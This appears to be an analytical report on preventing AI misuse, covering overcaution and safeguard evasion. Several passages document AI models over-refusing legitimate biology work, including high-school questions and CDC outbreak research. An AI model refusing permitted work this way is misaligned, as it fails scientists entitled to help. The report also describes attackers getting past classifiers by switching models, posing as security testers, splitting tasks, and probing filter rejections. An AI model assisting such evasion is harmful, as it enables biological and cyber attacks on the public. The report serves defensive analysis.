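|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
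| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then full classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. It uses about 40 times less computing than the single classifier. The gain in security is less certain, because testers found only eight flaws across the three newer designs, too few to rank them. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

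Most of the fall in the refusal rate, from 0.38 points in 2025 to 0.05%, did not come from the new design, since the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested by the end of 2025, but finding them was taking longer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, so providers seem to have put their strongest defences against biological misuse.

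Davies also found that more capable models were barely more resistant, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The institute, quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, says the difference usually comes from how much effort and money a company puts into its defences. A provider therefore can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable.

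In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generated universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes hours of expert labour a less useful measure, because a program can run continuously. The institute's June test of Claude Fable 5 concerned hacking, and the institute warned that the times from that test did not measure how robust the safeguards were, according to SC Media. In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

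*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when a user simply asks for help. The researchers, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 52 models 398 questions that they should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that they should answer. They counted whether a model gave the requested information, but didn't check whether it was correct. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most.

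A single topic, which the researchers kept secret, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic. Adding layers of protection doesn't help if they all fail to cover the same topic.

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, weeks after the original run. Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rate on the dangerous questions had hardly changed, but GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro's had risen by 28 points. None of Gemini's refusals came from an API-level filter in the original run, but almost all of them did in July. It still answered nearly all the harmless questions. This is good outside evidence that a filter can add protection with little effect on honest users, but it also shows how quickly a test result can go out of date.

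### Five cases from Anthropic's records

Tests can't show whether anyone with access to a dangerous pathogen is trying to use a model. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report described five biological cases, which the company believed were the first such evidence any company had published about its own platform. The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not assert that they intended harm.

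The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affected how it spread and evaded immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The block alone would have stopped one application, but Anthropic investigated further and found an unauthorised platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

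A second researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic judged their help to be limited and mostly clerical. Marshall and colleagues' results fit this account, since those two models refused only 28% and 41% of the dangerous questions.

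The other three cases got past the classifiers. In one, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same findings could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxy servers that a previously banned group of accounts had also used.

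The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims but within state-supported programmes. One told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so it did not cover research on new compounds. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which gave it clear grounds even though their purposes remained uncertain.

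Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in highly technical work, and that the safest way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it was already selling such access, but the cases support it. A virologist developing a vaccine could submit the same application as one developing a weapon.

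The five cases give little idea of how common such work is. A 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against this kind of use.

### The cost to legitimate biologists

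A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic could still mean frequent refusals for biologists, because most people never ask about pathogens. If one request in 200 concerned biology and all the refusals fell on those requests, the refusal rate for biology would be 10%. Tests that use only biology questions therefore give a better idea of what a scientist experiences.

In Marshall and colleagues' test, most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was best at refusing dangerous questions, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Those it wrongly refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones, such as general virology or biosafety. A virologist might run into these refusals every day, while a student of history or geography would rarely notice them.

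In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse more are also better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers then subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless version from its rate on the most sensitive one. A model that refused every request of the most sensitive kind and no harmless ones would score 1, and one that refused both equally often would score 0.

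Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions because it refused more harmless tasks without refusing more of the sensitive ones. The score is limited as a measure of safety because even the most sensitive tasks described legitimate research. On a separate set of 15 plainly harmful requests, all four Claude models refused every time.

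The wording of a request may explain some of these errors. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused to help with routine research at significant rates but failed to detect many hazards that the testers had concealed. Refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the underlying biology. Such a filter hinders honest scientists who use the normal technical terms and offers less protection against people who avoid them.

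Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms when it released Fable 5 in June with almost all biology blocked. At launch, an anonymous tester, seconds0, asked the model 120 multiple-choice textbook questions. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, while the older Opus 4.8 answered every question. The sample was small and included subjects that the tester expected the safeguards to block, so the overall block rate of 36% is weak evidence about normal use. Still, blocking all the high-school biology questions is hard to justify as a precaution against weapons.

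Overblocking can also interfere with public health. The Next Web reported that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) defended the broad block on the grounds that it allowed the company to release the model to everyone else weeks or months earlier. The company had since rewritten the classifier's constitution, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork.

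Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It offers those users verified access through a Life Sciences Verification Program, similar to the one for security work.

### Is effort the right measure?

Most of the test results measure effort in hours or attempts. This is reasonable for casual offenders, because somebody who asks a dangerous question out of anger or curiosity may give up after a few refusals, as many would-be motorcycle thieves did once they needed a helmet.

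A biological weapons project may take months or years, and an offender prepared to spend that long would hardly be put off by seven hours of work on a jailbreak. The offender needs to succeed only once if the jailbreak is universal and keeps working, and with enough attempts, somebody may eventually find one. A short delay matters least to Cornish and Clarke's predatory offender, who is committed and skilled.

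The offender's expertise matters as well as their patience. A novice depends on a long series of correct answers, so a filter that blocks most of them can ruin the project. A trained virologist can check an answer and may need help with only one difficult step, so whether the filter blocks that question matters more than the share it blocks overall. The classifiers are therefore better suited to stopping novices than experts, but the five cases that Anthropic described all involved experts.

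It is also uncertain how much a novice would gain from a model without safeguards. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without a model. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit, although the model seemed to help with some individual steps. This result offers little reassurance about current models. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that it could easily have missed a real effect. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help.

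Delay is more useful when it gives the provider time to act. Each failed attempt can leave a flag in the logs, and a user who needs thousands of attempts is easier to spot than one who needs three. This benefit depends on the provider keeping records, staff acting before the offender succeeds, and bans being hard to get round. The ban on the operator of the chikungunya platform was not hard to get round.

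To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests to Fable that its biology classifiers block before any answer appears. The charges matter little to a person who tries twice but could add up for an automated attack. Honest biologists also pay when their questions trigger the classifiers by mistake, although Anthropic charges only in the categories where it measures the fewest false alarms.

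Hours of testing are useful for comparing two versions of the same filter. To judge the protection against a patient expert, outsiders would also need to know how many attempts an ordinary account can make before staff investigate it and how long a banned user takes to return.

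## Finding and banning accounts used for cyberattacks

The safeguards described so far act before a user receives an answer. Providers also search their records afterwards for accounts used to break into computer systems or to build tools for doing so, and ban those accounts. An attack can take weeks and thousands of requests, so an attacker often leaves more evidence than someone who asks one dangerous question.

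### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the team that investigates misuse of Claude. The team gets leads from detection tools, the staff who enforce the company's rules, intelligence partners and public information. Investigators review the activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, which person or group was responsible. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and share relevant information with governments, partners and the public.

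The automated flags and the investigators provide formal surveillance (technique 10), because they can connect requests that look harmless on their own. Any network administrator might ask for a list of the computers on a network, but the request is more suspicious if the same user asked for help with stolen passwords an hour earlier.

Outsiders sometimes notice misuse first. The security firm Gambit exposed an attack in which a hacker used Claude to run thousands of commands on Mexican government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Anthropic also found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

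Such tips are a form of natural surveillance (technique 7), although they come more often from researchers than from passers-by. The senders can see things the provider can't, such as a victim's server or a radio station's broadcasts. A provider can help them by making misuse easy to report and by publishing the internet addresses that attackers use, much as better street lighting helps residents. Anthropic's September report includes such addresses for several groups.

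Sharing findings extends guardianship (technique 6) to organisations that can act where the provider can't. Once warned, a victim can change its passwords, and another AI company can look for the same attacker among its own users. Warning other AI companies matters because attackers use several models. Tech Brew (2026) reported that researchers believed the hacker in the Mexican case had also asked ChatGPT for guidance. OpenAI said it had identified and blocked attempts to break its rules.

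### What 832 banned accounts were doing

The most detailed evidence about who gets caught this way comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to classify.

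The researchers summarised what each user had done, extracted the methods from the summary, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers operate. The catalogue groups specific techniques under broader tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data from it. The 13,873 recorded observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Most users wanted help with preparation, especially writing malicious software and hiding it from security products.

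| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving from one computer to another inside a network | 6.5% |

The researchers also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of a user who clearly intends harm and builds working malware, but has no known victim. Multiplying would put the risk at zero, while adding still counts the intent and the malware. However, the score only measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

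Using Claude to move within a network was the strongest sign of a high-risk user. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Technical skill and the number of techniques were only weakly correlated with risk (0.28 and 0.27). Investigators with limited time therefore have reason to look first at users who are already inside somebody's network, but they would miss more than nine in ten of the banned accounts if they relied on this sign alone.

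The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also asked less often for help with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and more often for help finding accounts on a network they had apparently entered. Guru and colleagues concluded that attackers were using AI for riskier work without necessarily becoming more skilled.

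Some of the rise may come from better detection, as the researchers acknowledge. The scoring method could amplify this effect, because finding a victim that investigators would previously have missed raises the impact component of the score even if the attacker has done nothing new. The sample also excludes users who escaped detection, and users whom a classifier stopped at the first request would leave too little detail to qualify. The increase therefore describes the accounts that Anthropic caught and could classify, whose users may differ from attackers in general.

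The study also doesn't follow the users after their bans, so it can't measure prevention, which would require knowing how many gave up and how many returned under another name.

### GTG-1002: caught during the attack

One user in the study received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic calls this user GTG-1002 and believes it is a Chinese state-sponsored group. GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalogued techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, but GTG-1002 had automated the process of combining them.

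Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded. The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and each task looked acceptable on its own.

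Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the practical work. In one example, it spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, then a person spent 5–20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The disguise worked for a while, but the sustained activity led to detection in mid-September 2025. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human hacker could. This pace made the attack more productive but also easier to notice.

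Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. Banning accounts one by one was a compromise, because early bans can alert a group that its other accounts are at risk, while waiting gives it more time to attack. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so its total length is unknown.

The bans cut off the accounts Anthropic had identified but could not remove intruders from networks they had already entered. There was evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. For those victims, the warnings were probably more useful than the bans.

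### GTG-20006: six months or more

The second operation, GTG-20006, apparently lasted much longer. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes it as a Russian espionage operation whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole designs for a drone's vision system.

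The group used AI at every stage. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until none of them detected it. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognise a piece of malware, because the attacker has to build another. Automation can shorten or remove that delay.

GTG-20006 also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests to its own servers, which tried to install malware on their devices. Microsoft (2026) described the same hotel method on July 31 and attributed it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard that it calls Storm-2945. Anthropic and Microsoft were probably describing the same group. Anthropic's report refers to Microsoft's, and both mention device-code phishing, in which a victim enters a code on a genuine login page and unknowingly lets the attacker in. The malware in the two reports also has nearly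 the same name, "CloudSyncSvc" in one and "Cloud Sync Service" in the other.

If so, the operation lasted at least six months. Microsoft says Storm-2945's AI-assisted attacks began in February 2026 and the hotel attacks in early May, and at the end of July it described the intrusions as still ongoing. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation.

Anthropic did not disclose how it found GTG-20006 or when it banned the group's accounts. If it banned them before July 31, the group carried on without them. If it banned them later, the group may have had access to Claude for most of the campaign. A ban should at least have stopped the automatic rewriting of malware until the group connected its tools to another model, but neither company published evidence that this happened.

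### Whether a ban deters

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria set out the classical theory of deterrence in 1764. It holds that a penalty discourages crime if it is certain, prompt and severe enough to outweigh the gain. Under this theory, a rational offender holds back when the chance of capture multiplied by the severity of the penalty exceeds the expected benefit. Beccaria thought certainty mattered more than severity, which is consistent with what Clarke later reported from interviews with offenders.

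We can't tell how likely an attacker is to be banned, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. Deterrence also depends on the risk that attackers perceive. Most bans happen in private, so an attacker may not hear about them unless the provider publishes its cases. Publishing them can discourage hesitant attackers, though skilled ones may also learn what to avoid.

A classifier can stop a request within seconds, but a ban has to wait until somebody has connected the requests and judged the account. GTG-1002 had already broken into several organisations before it was banned.

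Severity is the weakest element. A banned user loses an account and perhaps the rest of a month's subscription. This could be a serious penalty for a security consultant who registered under a real name, but minor for a criminal with several false identities. The operator of the platform for virologists, described in the previous section, came back within days. If the attacker used a stolen API key, closing the account inconveniences its owner. Government hackers are even less likely to care, because they face little personal risk.

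Criminologists distinguish deterrence from incapacitation, which means making a person unable to offend, as prison does. A ban is mostly a weak form of incapacitation. It removes a tool until the offender replaces it, so how much crime it prevents depends on how long that takes. Surveillance adds to an offender's risk only if getting caught has unpleasant consequences.

### Arrests after a provider's report

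Reporting a user to the police can make the penalty much heavier. Several such reports have led to arrests, but the known cases concern threats of violence. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) covers a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he planned to kill an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, and police arrested him.

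The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) that a Florida man faced up to 25 years in prison on three charges, including aggravated stalking, after OpenAI told police he had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation, without prison. The police also had threatening messages he had sent directly to the woman, so the case did not depend on the chatbot records alone.

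Anthropic has made similar reports. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Florida woman who told Claude she would shoot up a sheriff's office. An automated system flagged the messages, staff read them, and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her, and she faced a felony charge. In San Francisco, a man threatened Anthropic's chief executive on a Friday, and the company notified police the following Tuesday. Police had not arrested him by early September.

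Comparable cases of hacking are hard to find. The OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (July 2026) records the arrest of a man who had used chatbots to learn how to break into police databases and a gaming website, but this short summary does not mention a report from a provider. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, but its account of the case mentions only bans. Provider reports may have contributed to other arrests, since investigations can take years and police don't always disclose how they found a suspect.

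Threats are in some ways easier to prosecute than hacking. The message may be strong evidence, and the sender often used a personal account and lives near the intended victim. A hacker may use stolen accounts to hide their identity and attack a company in another country. The provider can give police useful records, but police still have to connect those records to a person they can reach.

### Why most flagged users could be innocent

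Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10 million users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. It would flag 99 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 99 | 1 | 100 |
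| Honest users | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All users | 10,099 | 9,989,901 | 10,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 flagged users are malicious, or about 1%. In general, this share equals

(catch rate × share malicious) ÷ (catch rate × share malicious + false-alarm rate × share honest).

When offenders are this rare, a provider gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attackers. Catching every malicious user would add only one person to the 99 already caught, which would hardly change the result. If the provider instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, about 9% of flagged users would be malicious.

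A second check could help even more. If another detector had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 98 malicious and 10 honest users would remain, so roughly nine in ten flags would be correct. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because a security researcher who writes test malware may trigger both for the same reason. Verified access can help here, because the provider already knows what work the researcher does.

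In the original example, automatic bans would close about 100 honest accounts for every malicious one. Human review avoids many of those mistakes, but at ten minutes per account, one person would need about 42 working weeks to check every flagged account. Reviewers therefore need to rank the accounts, and they can use evidence such as movement inside a victim's network to decide which to check first.

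Review also intrudes on users' privacy. In the example, staff would read material from about 10,000 honest people to find 99 attackers. A provider can reduce this intrusion by running a second automated check before staff read anything, showing reviewers only the relevant part of a conversation, and recording who opened it.

Reviewers can also mistakenly restore dangerous accounts. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* covers a lawsuit against OpenAI over a user whom an automated system had flagged for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025. According to the complaint, the system deactivated the account, but a human reviewer restored it the next day, even though the logs contained the names of people the user was targeting. Police arrested the user the following January.

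Misjudging a user does more harm when it leads to a police report. On November 24, 2026, a South Korean man told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic gave his messages and user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. The Chinese newspaper 环球时报 reported in *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) that officers went to his home on December 2 with a special operations unit on standby, found no explosives, and concluded that he posed no real danger. He said he had been joking because one of Claude's answers had annoyed him. IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) that police were considering charges.

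Anthropic had correctly recognised the threat in the text but could not tell whether the man meant it. Police came to his door eight days after the report, which would have been a long delay if the danger had been real.

Users can't easily find out when an AI company might report them to the police. Anthropic's privacy policy permits disclosure to prevent serious harm, but Brinsa found no published threshold for human review or for calling the police. Brinsa also describes a study in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked Claude and other chatbots who makes these decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it did not know Anthropic's thresholds.

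How long a provider keeps its records affects both privacy and detection. If it deleted conversations after a few days, staff who looked through the logs or a hacker who stole them would see less of honest users' private lives. But investigators might then see only the most recent part of a campaign that had lasted months, and might be unable to tell some victims what the attackers had taken.

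## Stolen keys and resold access

A ban works only if the account belongs to the person misusing it. Many criminals now use other people's accounts, usually by stealing an API key. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after "large language model". Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's security business Mandiant investigated. Anthropic reports that several criminal groups now carry out attacks solely to get access to AI.

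### Where keys leak and who buys them

Programmers often leave keys by mistake in published code, phone apps and web pages, and criminals constantly search these places. Anthropic describes an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys. Other thieves break into companies' private systems or trick people into installing software that copies their logins.

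A cloud platform can also turn a harmless key into a valuable one. Google had issued keys that were meant only to identify a customer's project for billing, so customers had little reason to hide them. If a customer later enabled Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, the existing keys also gave access to Gemini. ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* reports that Google gave no explicit warning, and that the security company Quokka found more than 35,000 exposed Google keys in Android apps. One user claimed on Reddit that a stolen Google key had led to $82,314 in charges over two days in February 2026, compared with a usual bill of $180 a month. Google told The Hacker News (2026) that it had introduced measures to detect and block leaked keys that try to reach Gemini.

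Thieves often sell keys to brokers, who supply unauthorised resellers that Google calls "LLM Mixers". These resellers pool stolen keys, measure how much each customer uses and hide where the requests come from, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. When one key stops working, the reseller switches to another, so customers may not notice.

Resellers of stolen access can charge such low prices only because someone else pays for the usage. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a reseller that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use and left one victim with almost $1 million in costs. At that price, it would take about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the bill. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) names a service, Jet Night, that has a plan at the same price and that Google believes runs on stolen keys.

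Some buyers are criminals who don't want an account in their own name. Others live in countries the provider doesn't serve, or want to copy a model by collecting its answers in bulk.

Buyers can also become victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also gave customers software that stole their Anthropic logins, and sold those logins to other resellers.

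### What a thief gains

According to Anthropic, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it for computing at somebody else's expense, and hide their own involvement, because the activity appears to come from the owner's account.

*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers' access. In one case, attackers made over 500,000 requests in less than eight hours. Several victims had never switched on AI services in their cloud accounts, so they had no reason to watch for AI charges. The attackers switched the services on themselves.

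Other thieves use the keys for further attacks. When ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's AI keys during a break-in, they switched their own work to those keys, so earlier victims in effect paid for attacks on later ones. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation.

GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist, attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks for about a month in spring 2026, using only stolen keys. The activist spread requests over several keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft, from a platform for managing political campaigns, yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then published a tool for searching by name for people affiliated with a political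 movement.

Stolen keys defeat measures that rely on knowing the customer. The provider may have correctly verified the owner's identity, business and payment history, but those checks don't cover the person using the key. Microsoft, for example, limits its Azure OpenAI Service to customers who meet its eligibility criteria, but a thief with a customer's key gets the same access without having to qualify. Stricter checks could also make stolen accounts more valuable, because offenders would find it harder to open their own.

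To detect a stolen key, the provider has to look at how it is used. If a bakery's customer service bot starts probing a political party's website, the change is suspicious no matter who owns the account. A thief is harder to spot on the account of a large software company, whose own requests may vary just as much. But a stolen key, unlike an account opened with false papers, has an honest owner who receives the bill and has good reason to complain.

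### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Police monitor pawn shops because thieves steal less if they can't sell what they take. The same reasoning applies to resold API access. Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 is a well-documented attempt to disrupt that market (technique 14).

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group stole keys from several customers, including American companies, and built a service on them. Users typed an image description into the group's software, and the group's server forwarded the request to the Azure OpenAI Service, using a stolen key to authenticate it. The software also reported when Microsoft's filter rejected a request, which helped the group find ways around the filter. Microsoft alleges that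 the group generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and its claims came to include computer fraud, copyright violations and racketeering. It argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the group used .org and .net web addresses, and companies based in Virginia run the systems behind those addresses. A judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the service, and the filings became public in January 2025.

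In February, Microsoft named four people as the main developers of the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason. Three of the users it was still suing did not appear to have made any prohibited images.

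After the seizure, members speculated online about who the defendants were. Some published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. An illegal market depends on some trust between strangers, and the accusations may have damaged that trust. But Microsoft gave no figures for the use of stolen keys before and after the seizure, and frightened people may move to another service.

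Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. The outcome is unclear because Law360's case page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), lists the seizure order but no judgment. The wider trade continued after the lawsuit, and Google was describing a growing resale market 20 months after Microsoft named the defendants.

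Providers could also disrupt resellers without going to court. A provider could buy access from a reseller, send a request it would recognise in its own logs, and so identify the key the reseller was using. It could then cancel the key and warn the owner. Publicising frauds like GTG-50021's might also put off customers who think they have found a bargain.

### What key owners and cloud platforms can do

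The thefts Anthropic describes took place on its customers' systems, not its own. Customers who hold keys are therefore place managers (technique 9) for part of the setting, and so are the cloud platforms that issue the keys and bill for their use. Google and Microsoft recommend several measures, but each provides only partial protection.

| Measure | What it limits | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scan published code and apps for keys | How long a leaked key goes unnoticed | Keys stolen from private systems |
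| Replace keys regularly | How long a stolen key works | A thief who is still inside can copy the new key |
| Restrict each key to certain models and uses | What a thief can do or sell | Thieves who can create new keys |
| Cap spending and requests | The amount of free computing | Attacks that need little computing |
| Monitor usage and send alerts | How long misuse goes unnoticed | Alerts that nobody reads in time |

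Neither company gives a measured effect for any of these, but the reported losses allow rough estimates. At $100,000 a day, a thief could spend about $33,000 if an alert went unread for eight hours. If the owner replaced keys weekly, a thief who stole one on the first day could spend $700,000 before it expired. Weekly replacement is too slow to prevent a large bill, though it could have interrupted the attacker who used one key for three weeks.

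A spending cap works faster. If Google had enforced a $500 cap on the Reddit user's account, the theft would have cost at most $500 instead of $82,314. But a cap also cuts off the owner, so a company whose product depends on the model may prefer a large bill to an outage and choose alerts instead. A cap would also be less effective against someone like GTG-50029, who could spread requests over several keys.

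Cloud platforms could keep AI services off by default until a second administrator approves them, since attackers have switched on services that several victims had never used. Google advises customers to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident, but that relies on the customer noticing it.

David recommends treating AI keys like credit cards, but the two differ in who bears the loss. US federal law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. A cloud platform that can charge the customer for stolen usage has less reason to detect it. A similar limit for API keys would give platforms more reason to catch thieves, though it might also make some customers careless.

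### Identity checks on ordinary accounts

Identity checks reduce anonymity (technique 8), as displayed IDs do for taxi drivers. They make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and give police someone to look for. In late 2026, the main providers still ask for identity documents only in some cases. They separately vet users who want extra cybersecurity or biology capabilities.

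Anthropic began checking the identity of some consumer account holders in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. It can ask for the same photo ID and selfie that it uses in vetting for security work. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that the company told users this would affect a "small number of cases", but Anthropic has not published a figure.

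In April 2025, OpenAI introduced checks for organisations that use its API. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for business documents, personal identification or both before it gives access to certain products, features or models. A person can verify only one account or organisation, which limits how often a banned user can come back. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already have, so an offender who is satisfied with those models can ignore the check.

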